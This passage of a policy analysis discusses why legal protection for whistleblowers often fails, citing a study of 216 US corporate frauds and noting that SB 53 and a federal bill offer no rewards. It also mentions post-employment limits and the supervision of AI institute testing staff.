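Legal protection often fails in practice. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had lost much of their responsibility. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the law often pays whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, but only 14% in other industries. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers such a reward. Rewards might attract weak or dishonest complaints, but back pay covers only part of what an employee with millions of dollars in unvested shares could lose by speaking up.

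Post-employment rules limit what officials may do after they leave government. If Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model is right, closer supervision of how staff at the AI institutes test AI systems would probably do more to prevent co-optation than longer restrictions.
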